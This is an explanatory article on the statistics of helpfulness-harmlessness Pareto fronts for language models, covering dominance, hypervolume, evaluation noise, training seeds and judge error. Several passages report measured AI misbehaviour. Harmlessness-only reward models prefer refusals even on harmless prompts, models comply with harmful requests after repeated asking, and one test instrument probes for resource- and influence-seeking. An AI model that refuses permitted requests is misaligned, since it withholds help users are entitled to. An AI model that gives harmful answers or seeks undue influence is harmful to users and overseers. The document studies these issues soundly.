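# How certain is a safety-capability Pareto front? Estimating trade-offs between AI models from noisy evaluations and changing training runs

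## What is a safety-capability Pareto front, and what can be uncertain about it?

A Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats outright, where beating an option outright means being at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Engineers use Pareto fronts to weigh cost against strength, and investors use them to weigh return against risk. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use them to weigh how capable a model is against how safely it behaves.

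Safety and capability can conflict. A model that refuses more requests will refuse more dangerous ones, and probably more innocent ones too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two methods of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. LoRA saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and SafeLoRA is a variant meant to preserve safety. There was a trade-off on both Llama models, where SafeLoRA made the model safer but less capable than LoRA did with each of four datasets. On one Qwen model fine-tuned on a dataset called Science10k, SafeLoRA lowered both safety and accuracy, so it was simply the worse option.

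### Dominance and the front

Two scores can stand in for the two goals. The helpfulness score is the share of ordinary prompts that a model answers usefully, and the harmlessness score is the share of harmful prompts that it handles safely. Both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Take five invented models, each with scores from 400 ordinary and 400 harmful prompts:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
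|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.92 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it scores two points higher on helpfulness and one point higher on harmlessness, so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more helpful and B is safer. The Pareto front, also called the frontier, is the set of score pairs that no available model dominates. Here, it consists of the scores of A, B, D and E.

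A model can be on the front without being useful. For example, one that refused every request would score (0, 1), and no model in the table would dominate it.

Definitions also differ slightly on ties. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, drop a model from the front only if another model is strictly better on every objective. A model at (0.84, 0.78) ties with B on helpfulness, so it would stay on the front under their rule, although B dominates it under the standard rule. They reason that a user who cares only about helpfulness has no performance grounds for rejecting either model. With 400 prompts, scores move in steps of 0.0025, so measured ties happen.

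Then there is the line itself. A straight line from B to D passes through (0.79, 0.84), and none of the five models has those scores. A staircase is the more careful drawing, since it covers only the pairs of targets that some actual model meets. (A service that sent each prompt to B or D by coin toss really would average (0.79, 0.84). But then the coin-toss service is a sixth option, and it should have its own dot.)

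### The size of a front

To compare two fronts with a single number, people usually use hypervolume, the area between a front and a reference point, which is a fixed pair of poor scores. With three objectives, it is a volume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the measure of a union of boxes, one for each option, with the reference point at one corner of the box and the option at the opposite corner. The survey assumes that every objective is minimised. When higher scores are better, the reference point is at the bottom left of the plot instead.

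With the reference point at (0.5, 0.5), the area splits into vertical strips. The safest model whose helpfulness is at or beyond a strip's right edge determines that strip's height.

| Helpfulness range | Model that sets the height | Width | Height above 0.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | E | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.0420 |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | D | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.0532 |
| 0.74 to 0.84 | B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
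| 0.84 to 0.90 | A | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.0120 |
| Total | | | | 0.1372 |

The full square from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) has an area of 0.25, so the front covers about 55% of it. This means that if we pick a pair of targets at random from the square, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of the five models meets both.

C adds nothing to the total area because its box lies inside B's, but it reduces the credit B gets. Removing B from the five lowers the area by only 0.0028, because C still covers most of the area that would otherwise be lost. Without C in the collection, removing B would lower the area by 0.0100. Guerreiro and colleagues point out this side effect of dominated points, which matters when ranking models by what each one adds.

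Hypervolume is popular because if one set of models dominates another, its hypervolume is larger. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, only hypervolume-based measures guarantee this strictly. However, a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. For example, B alone covers 0.1020 and D alone covers 0.0912, yet neither dominates the other.

A hypervolume is almost meaningless without its reference point, because the choice of that point changes how much each model adds. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, leave the choice to the decision maker, and note that people commonly put the point at or near the worst value of each objective, or slightly below it. In the example, the area that only A covers is three times the area that only E covers (0.012 against 0.004). With the reference point at (0, 0), the ratio drops below two. With it at the worst scores in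 the table, (0.60, 0.70), neither A nor E adds any area.

### What one line may stand for

Suppose a developer publishes the staircase through A, B, D and E. A reader could take it as an estimate of at least three things, each with a different uncertainty.

The narrowest reading covers only these five models. Each has a true score on each objective, which nobody observes directly, and the true front is the Pareto front of those scores. Shan and colleagues set the problem up this way for a fixed list of language models, and look for a procedure that identifies the whole front correctly with a probability chosen in advance. The plotted front can differ from the true one because of evaluation noise, which is error in a fixed model's score from the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and the judge that grades them. Using more prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts but doesn't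 correct a biased judge.

A model's "true score" can mean its accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises a NIST report that separates the two. The intervals for the wider population are larger because they also include uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider population, since real misuse is unlikely to be limited to the 400 prompts on the list.

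A developer choosing how to train the next model has to compare training recipes. A recipe is the data, algorithm and settings of a training run, without the random seed, which is the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the data. A training run executes the recipe with one seed and produces a series of checkpoints, which are models saved along the way. Running the same recipe with a new seed gives somewhat different true scores, and this difference is called run-to-run variance. Testing A on a million prompts would not reveal it, because estimating it requires more than one run of the same recipe.

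On this reading, the front itself has a probability distribution. Tu and colleagues develop averages and quantiles for entire random fronts. The software package moocore estimates the attainment function, which gives, for each pair of safety and capability targets, the probability that a training effort yields a model that meets both.

In the widest reading, the front is the best that any training could attain. Economists face the same problem when they estimate the most that a firm could produce from given inputs by looking at existing firms. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (2010) describes a standard estimate, the free disposal hull, which is the same staircase. Anything no better than something already observed counts as attainable. If the scores were exact, the staircase could lie on or below the attainable front, but never above it. Any gap would come from models that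 nobody has trained, so extra prompts and seeds would not close it.

Researchers have approached the attainable front from different sides:

- Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, work out theoretical limits for two safety-aware ways of fine-tuning, which depend on things like how similar the datasets are. That is a long way from "any training".
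- Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, go at it with data. From about 7,000 checkpoints they estimate high quantiles of benchmark scores for a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these boundaries on earlier models and checked them on later ones. On four of six tasks the coverage error stayed below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept advancing.

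The mathematics result shows why the word "attainable" can mislead. Zhang and colleagues estimate what current practice can reach for capability alone, and that limit can change as practice improves.

Different users need different fronts. A company that must license one of the five models needs only the front of those five. Regulators often need the attainable front, which is the widest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) observes that oversight questions are rarely about a single fixed model, and more often about whether some alternative would be as accurate and do less harm. The claim that improving safety must reduce capability is also about the attainable front, so scores for five models cannot establish it.

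### Standard errors, intervals and probabilities

B handled 320 of 400 harmful prompts safely, so its harmlessness score is 0.8. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. For a share s out of n independent questions, the standard error is then the square root of s(1 − s)/n. For B, that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 400, or 0.02.

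A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.761 to 0.839. If the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions, so the example's 400 should be about enough, but a set of 50 harmful prompts would be too small.

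A posterior probability is how likely a statement is given the data, which is usually what people want to know. To calculate it, the analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different true scores seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results. If the prior favours no particular score and all the errors are independent and normally distributed, B's true helpfulness exceeds C's with probability 0.77, and its true harmlessness exceeds C's with probability 0.64. The probability that B truly dominates C is the product of these, about 0.49.

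So the one model that the plot shows as dominated has roughly even odds of being on the true front. There is also an 8% chance that C dominates B.

### Why error bars on the points do not give an interval for the front

Drawing a confidence interval around every dot does not show how uncertain the front is, though it is better than nothing.

One reason is that whether a model is on the front depends on other models' scores as well as its own. Suppose B had handled 315 harmful prompts safely instead of 320. Its harmlessness would be 0.7875, just below C's 0.79, and C would join the front even though its own scores had not changed. Liu and colleagues, who study fronts over all feasible algorithms, write that "frontier membership is a relational property". The same five answers would lower the hypervolume by only about 0.001, so an interval for the hypervolume gives little information about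 which models are on the front, and vice versa.

The intervals also need to be correct all at once. Five models with two scores each have ten 95% intervals. If the errors were independent, all ten would contain their true scores only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Comparisons have the same problem, and five models on two objectives need twenty of them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one test showed a false difference 19% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests reduced this to about 4%.

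A shaded ribbon around the line does not necessarily show how uncertain the whole front is. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports uncertainty for its fronts, which trace how well models could do by stopping their reasoning early, and correctly labels the intervals as pointwise. A pointwise 95% interval has 95% coverage at each position along the curve, considered separately. The chance that the whole true curve stays inside the ribbon is generally lower, and the ribbon alone does not show by how much.

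A joint statement needs a region that contains all the true scores at once. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, build one by giving each of k independently tested options a confidence level of 0.95 to the power 1/k. With five models that is about 99% each, and splitting it again over two scores widens every interval from 1.96 to about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate. They then remove an option only if the worst corner of some rival's box dominates the best corner of the option's own box. In the example, C survives easily because its best corner is (0.874, 0.847) and B's worst is (0.789, 0.744).

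The method errs on the side of keeping designs, so it can return a long list. Zhao and Eckman tested it on 1,001 designs for a queueing system, 72 of which were truly on the front. With 50 simulation runs per design, it kept all 72 in each of 1,000 repetitions, but it kept about 740 designs in total on average, because so many lay close to the front.

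## How do researchers draw helpfulness-harmlessness fronts today, and what uncertainty do they report?

Each trained model is one point on the plot, so drawing a front takes a series of models or, more exactly, policies. A policy is any fixed rule for turning prompts into answers, such as the coin-toss service described earlier.

### From one dot to a series

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each balance between the two aims. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high rewards. With one reward model per aim, a developer can add the two rewards in any proportion. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the goal of such training as a weighted sum, which for two aims is:

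J(π) = w · R₁(π) + (1 − w) · R₂(π) − f(π)

Here π is the policy, R₁ and R₂ are its average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and f is an optional penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rewards have no natural scale, so w = 0.5 does not mean the two aims matter equally unless the rewards are rescaled first. Kim and colleagues point out that even then, a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may not like the results of weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

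Early work produced only one point on the front. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Overman and Bayati (2025) observe in *Conformal Arbitrage* that this approach and several later ones fix the model at a single balance between the two. Producing five balances this way would require five training runs.

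Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, reduced the number of training runs needed for the series. The developer trains one expert model per aim, then averages the experts' parameters (the numbers inside the models) in proportion to the weights given to each aim. Two runs are therefore enough to plot any number of dots. The experts need the same architecture and the same starting point. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) add in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that no training optimises the models in between, because they come from a mixing rule. A related method instead mixes the two experts' probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word), so both models have to run whenever text is generated.

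A single model can also cover the whole range if the prompt states the preference. Lee and colleagues train theirs on prompts that open with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and shift training towards the preferences on which the model currently performs worst. This took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the GPU-hours needed to train one model per preference. They also found that the choice of training preferences can change the front. Preferences close to an even balance worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but made the front collapse for humour against helpfulness.

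Finally, a router can switch between a helpful model and a cautious one without training either.

| Method | Training runs for five dots | What the dots have in common |
|---|---|---|
| One model per weight | 5 | The starting model |
| Averaging two experts' parameters | 2 | Both experts |
| Mixing two experts' token probabilities | 2 | Both experts |
| Preference stated in the prompt | 1 | The entire trained model |
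| Routing between two existing models | 0 | Both models |

The last column matters for uncertainty because one unlucky seed displaces only one dot when five dots come from five runs, but can displace most of the curve when they all come from the same two experts. The curve will still look smooth in the second case.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

Take three invented policies: F scores (0.90, 0.60), G scores (0.70, 0.70) and H scores (0.60, 0.90). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. These are their weighted sums, without the penalty:

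| Weight on helpfulness | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.840 |
| 0.35 | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 0.65 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.700 | 0.660 |

G never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is 0.70 at every weight, while the better of F and H always reaches at least 0.75, so trying a thousand weights instead of five would not change the result. Yet G is the only acceptable choice for someone who needs at least 0.65 on both scores.

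Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain the problem geometrically. Each weight sets the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means pushing that line as far outwards as it can go while still touching a policy. That policy is always F or H, because G sits in a dent behind the segment that joins them. A front with such a dent is non-convex, and fixed weights miss the policies inside the dent. To reach them, Lu, Wang and colleagues change the weights during training.

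The dent matters less to a developer who can run two models than to one who has to release a single model. With two models, the developer could choose between F and H by coin toss and would average (0.75, 0.75), which dominates G.

Models trained to mark the ends of the front may not be on it. Lee and colleagues note that if both weights are positive and training finds the maximum, the resulting model is on the front. Putting all the weight on helpfulness doesn't guarantee this, because training then ignores harmlessness, and another model may be equally helpful but safer.

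Evenly spaced weights do not always produce evenly spaced behaviour either. Kim and colleagues asked models with different weights whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Apart from a few garbled tokens, the reply at equal weights was almost identical to the reply at one of the extremes, while weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 produced a different answer. Testing five weights can therefore give fewer than five useful points on the front.

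### What recent papers report

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a training method for cases where a step that improves one aim worsens the other. RACO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and limits how far any correction can favour the aim with the smaller weight. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers trained two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models at five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8. Two public models from the BeaverTails safety project scored the answers. RACO's fronts look better than those of two rival methods, but the paper doesn't report repeat seeds, intervals or the number of safety prompts.

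Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with each rival's at three of the weights. The published win rates all match, to within rounding, whole numbers of wins out of 166. If that is the number of comparisons, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% is about 7.6 percentage points either way. One of RACO's win rates is 50.6%, or 84 wins in 166, which could easily reflect no advantage. Of the sixteen win rates at weights of 0.5 and 0.8, eight are clearly above 50% and eight are compatible with a tie. This rough check covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so a second training run could change the results further.

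Overman and Bayati report a spread. Their router chooses between two replies that already exist in a dataset. GPT-4.1 scores both for helpfulness, and if one leads by a large enough margin, the router returns it. Otherwise, the router returns the reply with the less severe safety violation. They set the margin using 500 prompts, so that the average excess severity on new prompts should stay within a chosen budget. They repeat this for six budgets, which gives six points.

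They started from 3,552 prompts on which the more helpful reply was not the safer one. They repeated the procedure 30 times, each time drawing 500 prompts to set the margin and 500 others to test it. With a budget of 0.30, the router returned the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the average excess severity was 0.245. GPT-4.1 alone returned the more helpful reply 51.9% of the time, with an average excess severity of 0.676.

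These bars are useful, but they need careful reading:

- They show one standard deviation across the 30 repetitions, which describes how much a single test of 500 prompts varies. They are not 95% intervals.
- The safety guarantee concerns the average. With a budget of 0.40 the mean severity was 0.379 and the standard deviation 0.064, so if the spread is roughly normal, about a third of individual tests would have gone over budget.
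- The models stayed the same throughout. The bars therefore leave out any variation from training.

Overman and Bayati kept only the conflicting cases, so a rule that always returns the less severe reply should never match the more helpful one on these prompts, but it matched 15.6% of the time. The dataset's "safer" labels and its severity labels probably disagree on about one prompt in six, and more repetitions would not fix that.

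Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of training. Their method, PALM, picks a few policies that together serve every weight almost as well as a policy made for that weight would, and they measure the worst shortfall over a set of test weights. On a task that sets helpfulness against brevity, they trained with five seeds. The worst shortfall ranged from 1.2% to 3.7% with two PALM policies and from 9.7% to 11.1% with two policies at evenly spaced weights, so PALM did better with every seed. They used three seeds on another task, which combines four qualities including safety. Across the two tasks, they compared PALM with evenly spaced weights at seven portfolio sizes (numbers of policies), and the ranges did not overlap in six of the seven comparisons.

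Kim and colleagues compute the error bars in their main results from 5,000 bootstrap resamples, each time redrawing the set of test weights at random with replacement and recalculating the result. The bars therefore show how much the result depends on which preferences they happened to test. In the brevity example, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.06 points, almost four times the 0.28 points from resampling.

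Their helpfulness-harmlessness task had no repeated training. It mixed the token probabilities of two ready-made models, used 200 prompts, and always took the most probable token. The error bars again cover only variation across the test weights, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different 200 prompts.

Lu and colleagues build their fronts from checkpoints within each run, mostly for accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics, with one test on the security of code. They do not measure harmlessness in conversation, but their handling of repeated runs is relevant here. With the REINFORCE training algorithm, runs with identical settings converged at very different speeds, so they ran each method three times and reported the run that converged fastest. They applied the same rule to the rival methods, which is fair, but reporting only the fastest run hides the variation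 between repeats and can bias the result.

Their two main tables also suggest how much training can matter. A REINFORCE baseline with the same fixed weights averaged 837 tokens per answer and a clarity of 0.977 in one table, but 1,375 tokens and 0.830 in the other. The experiments in the second table used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively switched off a limit on the size of updates. The gap between the baseline's two results is larger than either new method's improvement over that baseline in length or clarity.

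| Study | Dots | Repeats | Prompts | Judge | What the bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, safety task | 5 weights | None reported | Not stated | Two reward-type models, GPT-5.1 | No bars |
| Overman and Bayati, safety task | 6 budgets | 30 data splits | 500 per test | Dataset labels | Choice of prompts |
| Kim and colleagues, safety task | 1 to 4 policies | None | 200 | Two reward-type models | Choice of test weights |
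| Lu and colleagues, REINFORCE runs | Checkpoints | 3, with 1 reported | Maths problems | Fixed rules | No bars |

None of the four papers reports error bars for a helpfulness-harmlessness front that cover both the choice of prompts and the training seed. RACO plots a front without intervals and appeared at ICML 2026, so such a front can get into a leading conference. A missing interval does not mean that a method's advantage is false. The papers also show that error bars on similar-looking plots can describe completely different things. Because the four papers were picked for their relevance, they cannot show what share of the field leaves out intervals or what AI companies do internally.

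### Where the two aims conflict

RACO and PALM both use learned models to score their safety tasks. If those models score harmlessness mostly by whether a response refuses, part of the measured trade-off comes from the scoring.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. For each of six base models, they trained three seeds on helpfulness comparisons, three on harmlessness comparisons, and three on both. They then tested whether each reward model gave the better answer a higher score.

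The harmlessness-only models did best on most safety tasks, but they nearly always preferred a refusal, even when the prompt was harmless. They preferred the right answer 98.7% of the time on prompts that a model should refuse, but only 5.8% of the time on prompts that sound dangerous and deserve an answer. The helpfulness-only models did better on these harmless prompts.

Harmlessness training helped on helpfulness tests where the wrong answer looks good on the surface. In one such test, models trained only for harmlessness picked the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 23% for models trained only for helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers.

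That may be too generous, because on an ordinary test of helpfulness the figures were 18% and 87%, almost the reverse. A model biased against polished, eager answers would show the same pattern, failing when the polished answer is right and succeeding when it is misleading, so the accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish robustness from this bias.

Training on both kinds of data did not combine their strengths. The mixed models scored below the helpfulness-only models on 11 of 17 helpfulness tasks, usually by less than three points, and were just as easy to fool with attractive wrong answers. Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention: of the cases that at least one single-aim model got right, the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. These averages overstate the loss, because when two single-aim models nearly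 always disagree, one of them is right almost every time, and no single model could be expected to match both. Retention was 0.87 for refusing offensive requests, a simple behaviour, but only 0.24 on the trickiest helpfulness test.

Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to lie inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to either aim served both. Copying those neurons' activity into a mixed model shifted its scores in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model. All the base models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so larger reward models may separate the two aims more.

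## How noisy is each model's position on the plot?

B's harmlessness score of 0.80 comes from one judge's grades of a single answer to each of 400 harmful prompts. Different prompts, new answers or another judge could each have changed the score, even without retraining B.

### Prompts and answers

Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Let p be the chance that B handles a given harmful prompt safely. B's true score s is then the average of p over all prompts of that kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a single graded answer into two parts:

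total variance = variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p)

The first part comes from sampling prompts and the second from sampling answers. When answers either pass or fail, the first part equals the average of p² minus s², and the second equals s minus the average of p². Adding them cancels the p² terms and leaves s(1 − s), the same quantity that gave B a standard error of 0.02 earlier. The ordinary standard error therefore includes both parts, but it doesn't show how large each one is.

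Collecting K answers per prompt and averaging them divides only the second part by K. With n prompts, the squared standard error is:

[variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / K] / n

Suppose model B always handles 70% of harmful prompts safely, always fails on 10%, and handles the remaining 20% safely half the time. Its average safety score is 0.80. The variance due to differences between prompts is 0.11, and the variance due to differences between answers to the same prompt is 0.05.

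| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 answer each | 400 | 0.0200 |
| 400 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,000 | 0.0173 |
| 400 prompts, unlimited answers | Unlimited | 0.0166 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 2,000 | 0.0089 |

For the same grading budget, new prompts help far more than repeats. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce, for example because experts have to write each one.

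Repeats can remove all the sampling error only if the score is meant to describe just those 400 prompts. Some benchmarks still compute their intervals from reruns alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 after Messing added the variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

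Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable one. Its answers then vary much less, but the score measures the model at that setting, and users may run it at a different one.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If B and C answer the same prompts, a prompt that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Subtracting their results prompt by prompt removes the difficulty they share:

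variance of the difference = variance of B + variance of C − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two models succeed and fail together. Wang calculated the noise in such paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models, on many tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what pairing can gain for two typical models that solve about half the problems:

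| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

On most tests, more of the paired noise came from answers than from prompts. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error from prompts was typically less than half that from answers. But the balance depends on the settings. On the coding test CRUXEval, most of the noise came from answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from prompts at 0.2, while the total stayed the same.

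Repeats can help much more in a paired comparison than in the earlier table, where they barely improved the estimate of one model's score. Pairing already cancels much of the prompt part of the noise, so averaging out the answer part can greatly reduce what remains.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that the variance of a paired difference is about s(1 − s), the same as for one model's score. The reasoning assumes that both models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, and that this chance is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. Under the particular beta distribution that Wang uses for these chances, each model's variance is half prompt noise and half answer noise. Pairing cancels the prompt noise, and the two models' answer noise adds up to s(1 − s). Without pairing, the variance would be twice as large. Wang tested the rule only on questions with correct answers,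 so it may fit refusals less well.

The earlier probabilities for B and C assumed independent errors, so they did not account for pairing. B's lead was 0.75 standard errors of the gap on helpfulness and 0.35 on harmlessness, which gave the probabilities of 0.77 and 0.64.

With pairing, only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models succeeds affect the comparison. B did better than C by 8 ordinary prompts and 4 harmful ones. The fewer prompts the models disagree on, the more convincing those margins become:

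| Assumption | Prompts with different results (ordinary, harmful) | B more helpful | B safer | B dominates C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 113, 130 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Wang's rule | About 54, 64 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Very similar models | 20, 20 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Anyone with the results for each prompt can count the disagreements to see which row applies. Readers can't do this if only the two averages are published. Even if the models were very similar, there would still be about a one in five chance that B doesn't dominate C, and separating them reliably would take many more prompts.

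### Prompts that come in groups

All of these formulas treat 400 prompts as 400 independent pieces of evidence. Safety tests often include several versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than it needs, with six wordings of each. To calculate the intervals, Kaplan resampled whole questions together with all their wordings. If each question has m wordings and their results have a correlation of r, the standard formula is that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If B's 400 harmful prompts were really 80 requests in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the standard error would rise from 0.020 to 0.035, so the 400 prompts would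 give about as much information as 133 independent ones.

Kaplan also had each of 40 model versions answer the questions twice, a check that any developer could copy. The true difference between each version's two sets of answers was zero. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance.

In the same study, the smallest change that a test with 35 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark could detect 80% of the time was between 11 and 23 percentage points. A one-point difference like the one between B and C would be too small to distinguish from noise.

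### Errors on both axes at once

The example uses separate lists of ordinary and harmful prompts, so the sampling errors on the two axes are unrelated. If a judge instead scores every answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the errors are negatively correlated, because a refusal tends to lower the helpfulness score and raise the harmlessness score. A sample that happens to produce many refusals therefore moves the dot up and to the left.

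To draw a joint region, the developer first estimates this correlation, r. One way is to resample the prompts many times, keeping both scores for each prompt together, and to record how the two averages move. The 95% region is then an ellipse of possible true positions that satisfy:

(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²) ≤ 5.99

Here x and y are the distances from the measured dot, in standard errors. The value 5.99 is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. B's ellipse extends 0.045 either side of the dot on helpfulness and 0.049 on harmlessness, whatever the correlation.

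The correlation changes how tilted and thin the ellipse is. With r = 0, the ellipse contains both (0.87, 0.83) and (0.87, 0.77), so both are plausible true positions for B. With r = −0.5, it contains only (0.87, 0.77). Crossed error bars would look the same in both cases.

The probability that B dominates C also depends on the correlation between the errors in the two gaps. Multiplying 0.77 by 0.64 gives 0.49, which is correct only if those errors are independent. The probability would fall to 0.44 if the correlation were −0.5 and rise to 0.55 if it were +0.5.

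### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how consistently models refuse. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

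Some of the flips come from mixing temperatures. When the temperature was held fixed, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped at 0 and 13% to 24% at 1.0. Many flips were also between refusing and hedging. Counting partial compliance as unsafe lowers the average flip rate across temperatures from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as safe lowers the rate to 11.4%.

Most of the prompts that flipped still had a clear majority label. When partial compliance counted as unsafe, the majority label covered 96.8% of a prompt's answers on average. The variance from answer sampling is therefore at most about 0.03, while the four models' refusal rates imply a total variance of about 0.14. This means answer sampling accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in a single model's refusal score.

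Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because a single answer from the Llama model matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time. This is good advice for finding out which prompts are dangerous. To estimate the average score, the developer would do better to add new prompts, because errors in single answers partly cancel in the average.

An average harmlessness score also understates the risk from repeated requests, because it counts single answers. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once. In the median case among these, a user would need to ask about twice to get a harmful answer.

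### Errors by the judge

In Larsen's study, two judge models labelled the same 35,005 answers. One classed 87.0% of them as refusals and the other 80.4%. Switching judges would have moved the harmlessness score by 6.6 points, more than three times B's standard error. Adding more prompts would not have removed this difference.

A small set of human labels can correct for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly safe answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it catches. The corrected score is:

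(measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, B's harmlessness of 0.80 becomes 0.70/0.85, or 0.824, and C's 0.79 becomes 0.812. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, the correction stretches the harmlessness axis without changing the models' order, so the same models stay on the front.

Correcting the scores can change which model ranks as safer if the judge catches a different share of each model's unsafe answers. Suppose it catches 90% of C's unsafe answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B writes them more politely. B's corrected score is then exactly 0.80, which makes C the safer model. C would join the front, a change that could not be predicted from the original scores alone.

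Correction also has a price, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. If humans had labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, B's standard error would rise from 0.020 to 0.032. Even with unlimited prompts it would stay at 0.022 until someone labelled more answers. (Much of this extra error is common to B and C if the judge treats them alike, so the gap between them suffers less than either score.)

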